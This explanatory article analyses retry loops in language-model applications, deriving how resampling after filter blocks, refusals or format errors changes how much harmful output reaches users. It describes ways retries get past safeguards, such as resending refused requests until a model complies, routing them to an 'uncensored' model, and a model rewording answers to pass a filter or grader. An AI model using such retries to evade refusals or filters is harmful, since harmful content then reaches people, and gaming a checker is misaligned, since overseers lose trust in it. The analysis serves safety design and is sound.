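# Retrying language-model requests with changed sampling settings: does it reduce harmful outputs?

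## How a retry loop works

A language model is a program that produces text in response to a request. An application built on one, such as a customer-service chatbot, passes the user's request to the model and shows the answer. Sometimes the answer is unusable because a safety filter blocks it, the model declines a harmless request, or the text is cut short or in the wrong format. Many applications then use a retry loop, which sends the request again until an answer passes a test or the allowed number of attempts runs out.

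In its safety guidance for developers who build on Gemini models, Google says that an application that detects harmful output can show an error message, show prepared text, or try the prompt again, "since sometimes the same prompt will elicit different outputs". Google gives no figure for how often the second output is safe. Each retry is another chance to get a good answer, but for some requests it is also another chance for a harmful answer to get past the filter.

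### Why the same request gets different answers

Language models generate text in tokens, chunks that average about four characters in English, according to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage*. At each step, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. A complete answer produced this way is a draw, and each retry of the same model produces a new one.

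A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest raw scores, and a high temperature spreads it out. A token with raw score z has probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Dividing by the sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to one.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, removes unlikely tokens. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method because text sampled from the full distribution tended to become incoherent. This happened because the distribution includes tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together were picked too often.

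Suppose the first word of an answer can only be "Sorry", "Here" or "First", with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| First token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1, top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% | 73.1% |
| Here | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% | 26.9% |
| First | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% | 0% |

In a simplified example, about one response in three sampled at temperature 1 opens with something other than "Sorry". Each later token depends on the tokens before it, so a response that opens with "Here" tends to continue quite differently. Real refusals depend on more than one word, but different early tokens can change the rest of the response in the same way.

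Two systems with the same temperature and top-p can also behave differently if they apply the settings in a different order. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) applies top-p first, to the model's own probabilities, and then uses temperature to reshape what is left. Other software may apply temperature first. In the toy example with T = 0.5 and top-p = 0.85, applying temperature first leaves "Sorry" as the only option, while applying top-p first leaves "Here" a chance of about 12%.

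According to OpenAI, the frequency penalty subtracts a fixed amount from a token's score for each time the token has already occurred in the sampled text, and the presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once if the token has occurred at all. With both penalties at 0.5, a token already used three times loses 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 points, which at temperature 1 cuts its odds against an unused token about sevenfold. OpenAI suggests values of roughly 0.1 to 1 for mild repetition and warns that values near 2 can noticeably degrade the text. The count covers tokens sampled earlier in the same answer, so it presumably restarts at zero on each retry, and the penalties would then not steer a second attempt away from the wording of the first.

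At temperature 0 the software takes the highest-scoring token, but answers can still vary. The number of other requests on the server changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 gave 80 different answers, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the effect to the same numerical cause. Other parts of the serving software can also change the output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the routine that computes attention, a core operation of these models, and got different text on 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

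Much of this variation is only in wording. The variation that matters for safety is between refusal, where the model declines the request, and compliance. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (a seed is the number that starts the random picks). A judge, which was another language model, classified every answer as refusal, partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one verdict. When temperature stayed at 1.0 and only the seed changed, which is close to what a plain retry does, 12.6 to 23.6 percent of the prompts received more than one verdict over five draws.

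These figures probably overstate how often a model switches from refusing to complying. They include prompts for which the responses varied only between refusal and a partial answer, and the judge's labels were slightly unreliable. A second judge agreed with 89 percent of them on the answers both labelled. The models were also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and are no longer current. Still, responses to some prompts varied greatly. One request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 compliances in 20 draws.

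### The five choices in a loop

Anyone who builds a retry loop has to settle five things, whether or not they think of them as safety decisions.

The trigger is the event that causes another attempt, which can be a filter block, a refusal or an unusable answer. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats a refusal like any other output by default, and its agents retry after a refusal only if the developer turns on a setting for it.

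Builders need to know what their provider means by "refusal", because the label can cover both a model declining a request and a separate safety classifier blocking it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* uses the word for filter blocks, in which the classifier stops a request or cuts off an answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists the model's own refusals separately, as ordinary text. But in Anthropic's billing guide for the model Claude Fable 5, both events return the same "refusal" status, and a further field identifies the classifier. A loop that reads only the status may treat the two alike, or may miss refusals that arrive as ordinary text.

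A retry loop can resend the same request unchanged, since a new sample already differs by chance. The exception is a loop that reuses the same random seed and settings, which OpenAI describes as the way to get mostly identical outputs. The builder can also have the loop change the temperature, top-p or a penalty, or add a safety instruction to the request.

Developers have less freedom to change sampling settings than they used to. Anthropic lets them set temperature or top-p on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default value of either, according to LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many providers. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who tried to set gpt-5-nano's temperature to 0.1 got an error saying that only the default of 1 was allowed. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says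 the service ignores temperature and top-p for that model, so a loop that lowers the temperature there would only repeat the request with the same settings, and the developer couldn't tell from the answer.

The third choice is what to check. An output filter is a classifier or model that labels a finished answer as allowed or blocked. Some systems also check the user's request, or check only the request. A retry gives an output filter new text to classify, but a filter that reads only the request gets the same text each time and will normally return the same result. Anthropic notes that its classifiers can decline a request before the model has produced any output, and warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually brings another refusal. Some loops check only the format, so a harmful answer in valid format passes.

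The acceptance rule is the test that a draw must pass to end the loop. The simplest rule accepts the first draw that the output filter allows, while a stricter one might require two filters to allow it. A refusal normally passes the filter, so it ends the loop unless refusals also trigger a retry.

Last, the builder decides what happens when the final attempt fails. A fallback is any response other than asking the same model again, such as sending a fixed message, handing over to a person, or using a different model. *Refusals and fallback* describes a procedure that falls back immediately, without retrying the same model. After a classifier block, the application sends the same request to up to three other Claude models, one at a time in a set order, until one accepts. If they all decline, the application receives the last model's refusal. A badly designed loop might instead deliver its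 final output even if the filter had blocked it, which would amount to switching the filter off for the requests whose outputs it blocked most often.

### Two requests, step by step

In a simple retry loop, an output filter checks each response sampled from the model. If the filter blocks a response, the system retries the request with the same settings. The user receives the first response the filter allows, or a fixed message after three blocked responses.

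A system administrator asks how to kill a frozen process on a server. The first draw is correct, but it contains a phrase about killing child processes, so the filter blocks it. The second draw gives the same advice in different words, and the filter allows it. The administrator gets an answer after a short delay and a second model call. If the filter had been reacting to the topic rather than the phrase, it would probably have blocked all three draws, and the administrator would have waited longer and received the fixed message instead.

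Another user asks for a text message that will frighten a former partner into handing over money. The model complies on the first draw, and the filter blocks the message. On the second draw, the model may refuse, in which case the filter allows the refusal and the user receives it. The model may instead comply again and the filter may block the message again, which leads to a third draw. Or the model may write a threat in milder wording that the filter fails to recognise, in which case the user receives the threat and the loop ends.

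The log shows one block, one retry and one accepted answer for that last outcome, just as it does for the administrator's. The loop's only information about harm is the filter's label, so a count of "successful retries" includes both harmless answers recovered by retrying and harmful ones that got past the filter. Telling them apart requires judging the delivered text separately.

### Measuring harm, and against what

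The harm probability, h, is the chance that a single draw is harmful for a particular request, model and set of settings. For the frozen process it is close to zero. Its value depends heavily on what counts as harm. For the unstable request in Larsen's data, a rough estimate is 8 in 20, or 0.4, if only full compliance counts, and 17 in 20, or 0.85, if partial answers count as well. Those 20 draws mix four temperatures, so neither estimate describes any single setting.

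Two more numbers describe the output filter. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful draws that it lets through, and the false-block rate, f, is the share of harmless draws that it blocks. A filter with m = 0.1 and f = 0.05 would on average pass 10 of every 100 harmful draws and block 5 of every 100 harmless ones. Refusals count as harmless draws here, even when the request was innocent and the refusal is useless.

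Delivered harm is the number of harmful answers that reach users divided by the number of requests. It is divided by requests rather than delivered answers because a retry loop usually delivers more answers than a system that stops after one block. The harmful share of delivered answers could therefore stay the same while more harmful answers reached users. The measure also doesn't account for severity, so a mildly insulting reply and a usable set of dangerous instructions each count as one.

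A loop's delivered harm should be compared with what the application would do without the loop. There are two natural baselines. With no check, the application delivers the first draw, whatever it contains. The administrator gets an answer immediately, and the second user gets the threat. Under block-once, the application makes one draw, checks it, and shows a fixed message if the filter blocks it. Both users in the example receive the fixed message, so the administrator loses a good answer and the second user gets no threat.

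Comparing a retry loop with a system that has no filter measures the combined effect of the filter and the retries, so the loop can look good just because it contains a filter. A block-once system uses the same filter and the same first response but doesn't retry, so any difference in how much harmful output the two systems deliver comes from what happens after the first block.

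## Calculating whether retries add or remove harm

Under block-once, a harmful answer reaches the user only if the first draw is harmful and the filter misses it. A retry loop delivers harm in those cases and also when the filter blocks the first draw but misses a harmful one on a later attempt. So if every attempt uses the same settings and the draws are independent, a retry loop can't deliver less harm than block-once with the same filter. The increase may be tiny or more than fivefold, depending on the request.

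### One request

Suppose a request produces harmful output with probability h, and a filter misses harmful outputs at rate m and blocks harmless ones at rate f. We assume for now that the draws are independent, so a block on one attempt doesn't change the odds on the next.

The filter blocks a draw in two cases. Either the draw is harmful and the filter catches it, which has probability h(1 − m), or the draw is harmless and the filter blocks it by mistake, which has probability (1 − h)f. The chance that the filter blocks any one draw, r, is the sum of the two:

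r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

With no check, delivered harm is simply h. With block-once it is hm, because the draw has to be harmful and the filter has to miss it. In a loop, the second attempt happens only if the filter blocked the first, so it adds r × hm. The third attempt adds r² × hm, and so on. If the user gets a fixed message after k blocks, delivered harm is

hm(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = hm(1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

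The sum in brackets is also the average number of draws the loop makes for this request, since the first draw always happens, the second with probability r, and so on. The loop's delivered harm is therefore the block-once figure multiplied by the average number of draws, so a request that takes three draws on average has three times the block-once harm.

More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the harmful share of those answers stays the same. The loop accepts an answer with probability 1 − r^k, and dividing delivered harm by that probability gives hm/(1 − r), which doesn't depend on k. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) similarly argues that when software keeps generating computer programs until one passes a set of tests, resampling can't lower the chance that a wrong program passes.

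The table uses m = 0.1 and f = 0.05 for two requests. Draws are harmful 2 percent of the time for the ordinary request and 90 percent of the time for the risky one.

| Delivered harm | Ordinary request (h = 0.02) | Risky request (h = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2% | 90% |
| Block-once | 0.200% | 9.0% |
| Up to 2 attempts | 0.213% | 16.3% |
| Up to 5 attempts | 0.214% | 31.2% |
| Up to 10 attempts | 0.214% | 42.4% |
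| Unlimited attempts | 0.214% | 48.6% |

For the ordinary request, the filter blocks only 6.7 percent of draws, and nearly three quarters of those blocks are mistakes. Retrying is useful here and takes little extra compute. Allowing three attempts reduces the chance of ending with the fixed message from 6.7 percent to 0.03 percent, and delivered harm barely changes.

For the risky request, the filter blocks 81.5 percent of draws, and almost all of the blocked draws are harmful. A loop with no retry limit would make 5.4 draws on average, and each draw would have a 9 percent chance of being harmful and passing the filter. Nearly half of the answers the loop accepted would be harmful.

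Even then, the loop delivers less harm than no check, however many attempts it makes, as long as the filter passes harmful draws less often than harmless ones. As the number of attempts grows, delivered harm approaches hm/(1 − r), which is less than h whenever m is less than 1 − r. The chance that a draw passes, 1 − r, is an average of m (the pass rate for harmful draws) and 1 − f (the pass rate for harmless draws), weighted by how common each kind is. So m is less than 1 − r whenever it is less than 1 − f. In the example, m is 0.1, well below the 1 − f of 0.95.

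The example's filter is somewhat optimistic. *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, a 2026 paper on AI agents that search the web, reports a test in which an output filter cut the rate of harmful answers from 24.6 to 3.6 percent, averaged over eight models answering without web search. That implies a miss rate of about 0.15. The filter's false-positive rate was 7 to 9 percent. With m = 0.15 and f = 0.08, the risky request would result in a harmful answer reaching the user 13.5 percent of the time under block-once and 43 percent of the time with five attempts. When an agent had searched the web first, the filter's false-positive rate rose to between 21 and 25 percent, which would cause many more retries in a loop.

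### Published versions of the formula, and a test

Iyengar (2026) derives the same formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for systems that generate many solutions to a maths or coding problem and submit one that a checker has accepted. There, the formula is the chance that the submitted solution is correct. Replacing "correct" with "harmful" gives the formula above.

Iyengar's procedure generates all the solutions first and picks at random among the accepted ones, while a retry loop stops at the first accepted one. The proof shows that this makes no difference when all the draws come from the same model and settings. If each solution gets a random place in a queue, the first accepted one is a random pick from all the accepted ones. A bound in the same appendix also applies to retry loops. Delivered harm can't exceed k × hm, which is useful when r is unknown. For the risky request with five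 attempts, the bound is 45 percent and the exact figure is 31 percent.

The same paper shows that block-once can discard good outputs. Iyengar looked at an AI agent that fixes reported software bugs, with a language model checking each fix. With one attempt per bug, the check lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

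Watts and Sokol (2026), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, ran a loop of this kind on a single maths question. GPT-4o-mini first solved the problem. A scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer, and the model's next reply was incorrect in 62 of 100 trials. In the main experiment, six checkers, each a separate call to the same model, voted on every reply, and the system drew new replies until enough checkers approved one.

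The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its predictions and measured acceptance rate both fit a threshold of three. At three, the checkers' individual approval rates make the panel equivalent to a single filter with m of about 0.11 and f of about 0.05, close to the values in the example. The paper's version of the formula predicted that 15.5 percent of accepted answers would be wrong, and 15.6 percent of the 1,000 answers the system accepted were wrong.

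The same run can be used to estimate how block-once would have performed. The model generated 2,405 replies to get 1,000 accepted ones, of which 156 were wrong. If a first draw behaves like any other, block-once would have delivered a wrong answer about 6.5 percent of the time and no answer 58 percent of the time. The wrong-answer rate was 15.6 percent with retries and about 62 percent unchecked. These results support the arithmetic, but they come from a single maths question, so they don't show how often real loops deliver harmful text.

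### A mix of requests

Requests in real traffic differ widely in how likely they are to produce a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that this probability was low but not zero for many harmful requests, and that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change it by several orders of magnitude. The calculation therefore has to use a separate h for each request and then average the results.

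Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests, of which 99,000 are like the ordinary request above and 1,000 are like the risky one.

| Policy | Harmful answers delivered | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,880 | 2.88% |
| Block-once | 288 | 0.29% |
| Up to 5 attempts | 524 | 0.52% |

The loop delivers 82 percent less harm than no check and 82 percent more than block-once. A report on the loop could accurately quote either figure.

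The loop returns far fewer harmful answers than no check because its filter catches most harmful draws in both groups. It returns more than block-once because each retry gives the filter another chance to miss a harmful draw. Of the 236 additional harmful answers, 222 come from the 1,000 risky requests and 14 from the 99,000 ordinary ones.

In exchange, the retry loop delivers about 6,850 more harmless answers than block-once. On ordinary requests, retrying recovers about 466 harmless answers for every additional harmful one. On risky requests, the ratio is about one to one. Many of those harmless answers would be refusals, which probably help the user little more than the fixed message does.

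The share of risky requests is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Five attempts would deliver 17 percent more harm than block-once if risky requests made up 0.1 percent of traffic, and about three times as much harm as block-once if they made up 10 percent.

Allowing more attempts raises the harmful share of accepted answers across the mix of requests, though not for any single request. The share for the mix is 0.31 percent with one attempt and 0.53 percent with five, and it approaches 0.70 percent as the number of attempts grows. The next table shows why.

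| Attempt | Requests that reach it | Risky requests among them | Harmful share of the answers accepted at this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7,448 | 11% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 1,109 | 60% | 11% |
| 4 | 571 | 95% | 38% |
| 5 | 443 | 99.5% | 48% |

Most ordinary requests get an answer on the first attempt and need no retry. Risky requests keep getting blocked, so they make up a growing share of those that remain. By the fourth attempt, almost all the remaining requests are risky and more than a third of the answers the loop accepts are harmful, even though no individual request has become more dangerous. A stopping rule can use this pattern, because repeated blocks are evidence that a request is risky.

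Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect in code. They generated 200 programs for each task in a standard set of programming problems, accepted the first one that passed the basic tests, and then ran stricter tests to see whether it was correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Easy tasks dropped out early, and the hard tasks that remained were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the basic tests. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for other model families, a difference the researchers couldn't explain.

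They also model the effect with two kinds of task, easy and hard, much like the two kinds of request here. With the values they measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 42 percent of tasks are hard initially. By their formula, that share rises to 83 percent among tasks left after one rejection and 97 percent after two.

Putting the average harm probability into the single-request formula therefore gives the wrong answer. In the 99-to-1 mix, the average h is 0.0288, and the formula gives delivered harm of 0.31 percent with five attempts. The correct figure is 0.52 percent. Multiplying the block-once figure by the average number of draws across all traffic, about 1.1, has the same flaw. Neither method accounts for risky requests having both more draws and more harm per draw than average.

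### Retrying after a refusal

So far a refusal has counted as a harmless answer that ends the loop. Some loops retry refusals as well, usually because models sometimes decline innocent requests. Let c be the probability that the model complies on a single draw. The chance of at least one compliant answer in k attempts is

1 − (1 − c)^k

If a model complies with an innocent request 70 percent of the time, three attempts raise the chance of at least one compliant answer to 97 percent. The same calculation applies to a harmful request that the model almost always refuses. If it complies 1 percent of the time, the chance is 9.6 percent after 10 attempts and 63 percent after 100.

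Some applications run this loop first and send only the accepted answer to the output filter. Suppose 10,000 users each make a harmful request with c = 1 percent, and the filter's miss rate is 10 percent. With one draw each, the model complies about 100 times and the filter misses about 10 of the answers, so delivered harm is 0.1 percent. With up to 10 attempts each, the model complies for about 956 users and the filter misses about 96 of the answers, so delivered harm rises to 0.96 percent, almost ten times as high.

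The filter is as accurate as before. In the single-draw system, the model refused 99 percent of these requests, leaving the filter nothing to catch in those cases. The loop discards refusals and draws again until the model complies, so the filter receives answers selected for compliance. Testing the filter on unselected answers would give the correct miss rate but greatly understate how many harmful answers reach it.

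Delivered harm in this design is m(1 − (1 − c)^k). It can't exceed m, which is 10 percent here, because each request passes through the filter only once. Filtering every draw inside the loop gives nearly the same figure if a block ends the loop, because the filter lets nearly all refusals through.

The limit disappears if filter blocks also trigger retries. The loop then continues until the model complies and the filter misses the result, an outcome with probability cm = 0.1 percent per draw. After k attempts, delivered harm is 1 − (1 − cm)^k, which is 1.0 percent for 10 attempts, 9.5 percent for 100, and approaches 100 percent as k grows. Each trigger may look reasonable by itself, but when both are used, a harmful request can end safely only by running out of attempts.

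The same formula covers all of these cases. If A is the chance that a draw is harmful and delivered, and R is the chance that a draw leads to another attempt, then delivered harm is A(1 − R^k)/(1 − R). For filter blocks alone, A = hm and R = r. For refusals with one final check, A = cm and R = 1 − c. For both triggers, A = cm and R = 1 − cm. To apply the formula to a new design, a builder only has to work out which draws end the loop and which restart it.

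Differences between requests matter here too. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied repeated attempts to solve maths problems and to get harmful answers from models. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt so far had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula (1 − c)^k implies. The average of this chance over many prompts usually shrank much more slowly, following a power law (proportional to k^−b for some constant b).

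The share of prompts with no success falls slowly when some prompts have a very low chance of success, c, on each attempt. Suppose c is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of prompts. The average of (1 − c)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so after nine attempts a tenth of the prompts still have no success. If every prompt had c = 0.5, only 0.2 percent would. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of prompts near c = 0 is proportional to c^(b−1), the average follows a power law with exponent b, and that under mild conditions the reverse also holds. Llama 3 8B was an exception, but it is consistent with the theory because every harmful prompt succeeded against it within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average's fall.

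Their calculation involves no filter, so it describes a refusal loop that delivers any compliant answer. Using the average c overstates the result for this loop, whereas using the average h understated it for a loop that retries blocked answers. If every request had c = 1 percent, 10 attempts would produce compliance on 9.6 percent of requests. If 2 percent of requests had c = 50 percent and the rest had c = 0, the average would still be 1 percent, but 10 attempts would produce compliance on only 2 percent. Iyengar reports a similar gap for maths problems. One model solved 27 percent of problems on an average attempt, which would imply 96 percent solved within 10 attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The measured figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

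### Settings that change between attempts

Many retry loops change something between attempts. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that revises an answer it judges unsafe, using feedback and stricter instructions, for up to three rounds. If the answer still fails, the system blocks it and advises the patient to consult a professional.

With changing settings, each attempt has its own values. Attempt 1 has h₁, m₁ and f₁, which give a block probability r₁, and later attempts follow the same pattern. Delivered harm is

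h₁m₁ + r₁h₂m₂ + r₁r₂h₃m₃ + …

Each term is the chance of reaching an attempt multiplied by the chance that the attempt delivers harm, so no term can be negative. A safer second attempt can limit how much harm the loop adds, but it can't remove harm the first attempt already let through.

Suppose the risky request starts at h = 0.9, and changing the settings lowers it to 0.1 on every retry, with the filter unchanged. Three attempts deliver harm 9.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.3 percent if the settings stay the same and 9 percent under block-once. Almost all of the 9.9 percent comes from the first attempt. Using the safer settings from the start would lower the block-once figure to 1 percent. A builder who has found safer settings should therefore ask why the first attempt doesn't use them, though there may be a good reason, such as worse answers to ordinary requests.

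The chance that a retry delivers harm is the harm probability h times the miss rate m, and both can change. Suppose new instructions halve h from 0.9 to 0.45 but also make the harmful answers milder in wording, so that m rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance that a retry delivers harm then rises from 9 to 13.5 percent.

Switching models can have the same effect. Iyengar compared 17 models on programming tasks and found that the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o, a much stronger one. Safety filters may not follow the same pattern, but this variation is a good reason to measure m again for every model and every group of settings in the loop.

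The order of attempts also matters when the settings differ between them. A retry loop accepts the first answer that passes, so the early settings have the most influence. Iyengar's formula for several models doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a random choice among all the accepted answers.

### When draws or filter errors are not independent

The formulas assume that draws for a given request are independent. The clearest exception is a loop that reuses the same seed and settings. If the model returns the same text and the filter gives the same result, every retry fails, so the loop delivers as much harm as block-once while adding delay and cost.

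If the model keeps producing near-duplicate answers, one block makes another more likely, so the loop will recover fewer good answers and deliver less harm than the formula predicts. Iyengar says the derivation leaves out near-duplicates and warns that they may bias its forecasts, especially when the number of draws is large.

Filter errors can also cluster by topic. Suppose the filter misses 20 percent of harmful draws for half of the risky requests and none for the other half. The average miss rate is still 10 percent, and block-once still delivers harm on 9 percent of risky requests. Five attempts deliver harm on 26 percent, compared with 31 percent when every request has the same miss rate. The figure is lower because requests on which the filter makes mistakes tend to get an output through, and so stop retrying, sooner, while the rest never deliver harm.

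A filter may miss some harmful answers to a request much more easily than others. This doesn't affect the result when each fresh draw gets a single filter verdict, because m already averages over those answers. It matters when several checkers vote on the same draw, since an answer that misleads one checker may well mislead the others. Watts and Sokol saw this in a second experiment, in which a customer-service bot had to keep a password secret. They predicted a failure rate of 2.2 percent by treating all bad answers as equally easy to approve, but measured 3.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.3 to 4.5 percent. A second prediction, which gave each sampled answer its own approval rate, was too high at 4.2 percent but fell within the interval.

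The most worrying kind of dependence arises when the loop gives the model information about the block. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which one model proposes prompt changes and another grades them. After a rejection, the first model receives the grader's feedback and tries again, up to three times. The paper acknowledges that such a loop can "converge on the grader rather than on the task". In a safety loop, the equivalent would be the model rewording its answer to pass the filter while keeping the harmful content.

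Suppose feedback raises the miss rate m on retries from 0.1 to 0.3 and leaves h at 0.9. Five attempts would then deliver harm 59 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for independent draws. Feedback might instead lower h enough to outweigh the higher miss rate. To find out which happens, a builder has to measure h and m on the retries themselves, using requests whose first answer the filter blocked.

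## Choosing what triggers a retry

A retry loop returns the first answer that doesn't trigger another retry. If filter blocks trigger retries, the loop resamples until an answer passes the filter. If refusals trigger them, it resamples until the model complies, and if unusable answers do, until the text fits the required format. Only the filter checks for harm, and retrying on refusals or unusable answers can reduce safety without the builder noticing.

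Developers have good reasons to use each trigger. Filters block harmless answers, models decline innocent requests, and software that expects a list of dates can't use a paragraph of prose. Several companies and one government institute document how to set up these triggers, but their documentation has no figures on how many developers use them or how the retries changed the answers users received.

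### Retrying a blocked answer

In the worked example, retrying after a block mostly recovered good answers on the ordinary request, while almost every block on the risky request was correct. Google's advice to retry a prompt applies to this trigger, but Google doesn't say how many times to retry or when a retry is better than an error message or a prepared reply. In the same guidance, Google suggests blocking overtly abusive or adversarial requests and sending a prepared reply.

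A builder can combine the two suggestions by checking each request and allowing retries only for those that pass. This would remove some of the risky requests that otherwise accumulate in later attempts, where most of the harm from retries occurs. The benefit depends on how accurate the check is, and some requests that look ordinary still lead to harmful answers.

Google also suggests limiting how many queries each user can send in a given period. Automatic retries weaken this limit if it applies to requests. A user allowed 20 requests an hour, with up to four attempts per request, can get up to 80 draws an hour. Limiting draws instead of requests would fix this.

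LiteLLM lets developers set a separate retry count for each type of error. LiteLLM's *Router* gives one example with three retries for content-policy errors and another with four. The general default is zero, so developers have to turn retries on. With three retries, or four attempts in total, the risky request would deliver harm 27 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent under block-once.

That calculation assumes that the error came from a check on the answer. A content-policy error can also mean that the provider rejected the request itself. All four attempts would then normally fail in the same way, and the retries would add delay but no harm. LiteLLM translates the errors of many providers into one content-policy type, so a developer who sets the retry count should find out which one the provider's error means. In one of the examples, authentication errors get no retries, presumably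 because retrying wouldn't correct a wrong password. Rejected requests probably shouldn't be retried either.

### Retrying a refusal

Retrying refusals makes a compliant answer more likely, whether the request is harmless or harmful. Suppose an application receives 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which the model refuses half the time, and 1,000 harmful requests, which it refuses 98 percent of the time. The table shows how many requests of each kind get a compliant answer.

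| Attempts allowed | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 20 |
| 3 | 875 | 59 |
| 10 | 999 | 183 |

Going from one attempt to three recovers 375 harmless requests and adds 39 harmful ones. Going from three to ten recovers only 124 more harmless requests and adds 124 more harmful ones, because most of the harmless requests are no longer being retried. These are counts before any output filter.

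LiteLLM's documentation gives an example of such a rule. A short function searches the model's answer for the phrase "i don't think i can answer". If it finds the phrase, LiteLLM counts the call as failed and sends the request to another model. The heading describes that model as "uncensored", so the rule sends declined requests to a model that is less likely to decline them. The example is old (the first model is GPT-3.5 Turbo), and its test request is a friendly greeting. It is there to show how the feature works, not to recommend it for any particular application.

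A rule that searches for one phrase misses most refusals. It would count "I can't help with that" as a success. The comparison is also case-sensitive, so unless LiteLLM converts the answer to lower case first, the rule would miss even its own phrase when the model capitalises "I". These misses make the loop safer, because it stops at the refusal instead of retrying. But the builder would think the application retries refusals when it mostly doesn't. The rule can also throw away a good answer that contains the phrase, such as one in which the model answers three questions and says it can't answer a fourth.

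Longer lists of phrases have problems too. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent 50 harmful requests 100 times each with the same wording. A keyword check counted an answer as successful if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases. By that test, all 50 requests succeeded at least once, but when the researchers read the answers, they found a real success for only about 42 percent of the requests. Answers without a refusal phrase can be incoherent or fail to address the request, and a loop that retries until the refusal phrases disappear would accept them.

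In their own reading, the researchers still found that about 21 of the 50 requests eventually got a harmful answer without any attempt to trick the model. Any single answer to an unchanged request was unlikely to be harmful.

### When a "refusal" is really a block

A setting's name doesn't always match what triggers it. According to UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the "retry_refusals" option in UK AISI's Inspect responds to outputs with the status "content_filter", which normally means that a filter stopped the answer. If a model declines in ordinary prose, the output usually has a different status, so the option doesn't retry it. Claude Fable 5 may be an exception, because Anthropic gives the model's own refusals and its classifier's blocks the same status.

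UK AISI says it offers the option because some requests are "near the decision boundary of a filter" and succeed if the software tries again, but Anthropic warns that a refused request will usually be refused again by the same model. Both can be true, because if a filter scores one answer just above its threshold, slightly different wording can bring the next answer below it, while a request far above the threshold fails every time. UK AISI doesn't say what share of blocked requests are close enough to the boundary for a retry to help.

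Inspect's agents have different default numbers of refusal retries. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* lists none for the basic agent and three for the "deep agent", which is meant for long tasks. UK AISI's *Deep Agent* states that the three retries also apply to subagents, separate model sessions that handle parts of the task. The count restarts at each step. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that an agent with three retries has failed only after four consecutive refusals in one step.

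Whether a filter block triggers a retry matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents take many steps. Suppose a filter blocks half of all attempts at each of ten steps, and the attempts are independent. Without retries, the agent completes all ten steps about 0.1 percent of the time. With up to three retries per step, it completes them about 52 percent of the time. The retries help harmless tasks get past an oversensitive filter, but they also let through about half of harmful tasks, almost all of which the filter would otherwise have stopped.

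UK AISI uses these retries to get a better estimate of a model's ability. Inspect measures what models can do, and a task that ends in a refusal typically scores zero, just like a failed attempt. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a review of 6,390 test transcripts, treats refusals as a quality problem, alongside faults in tool use. Most applications, such as public chatbots, aren't trying to measure the most a model can do, so their builders shouldn't take the default of three as a safety recommendation.

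### Retrying an unusable answer

An unusable answer is empty, incomplete or in the wrong format. Refusals are often in the wrong format too, so a rule that retries unusable answers to fix technical faults can also retry refusals.

Suppose an application writes marketing emails and requires each answer in JSON, a standard data format. A user asks for an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords, and the model declines in ordinary prose. The application can't read the refusal as JSON, so it records a formatting error and tries again. If the model complies 2 percent of the time, always in the right format, five attempts produce the email 9.6 percent of the time. When they do, the log shows up to four formatting errors followed by a success.

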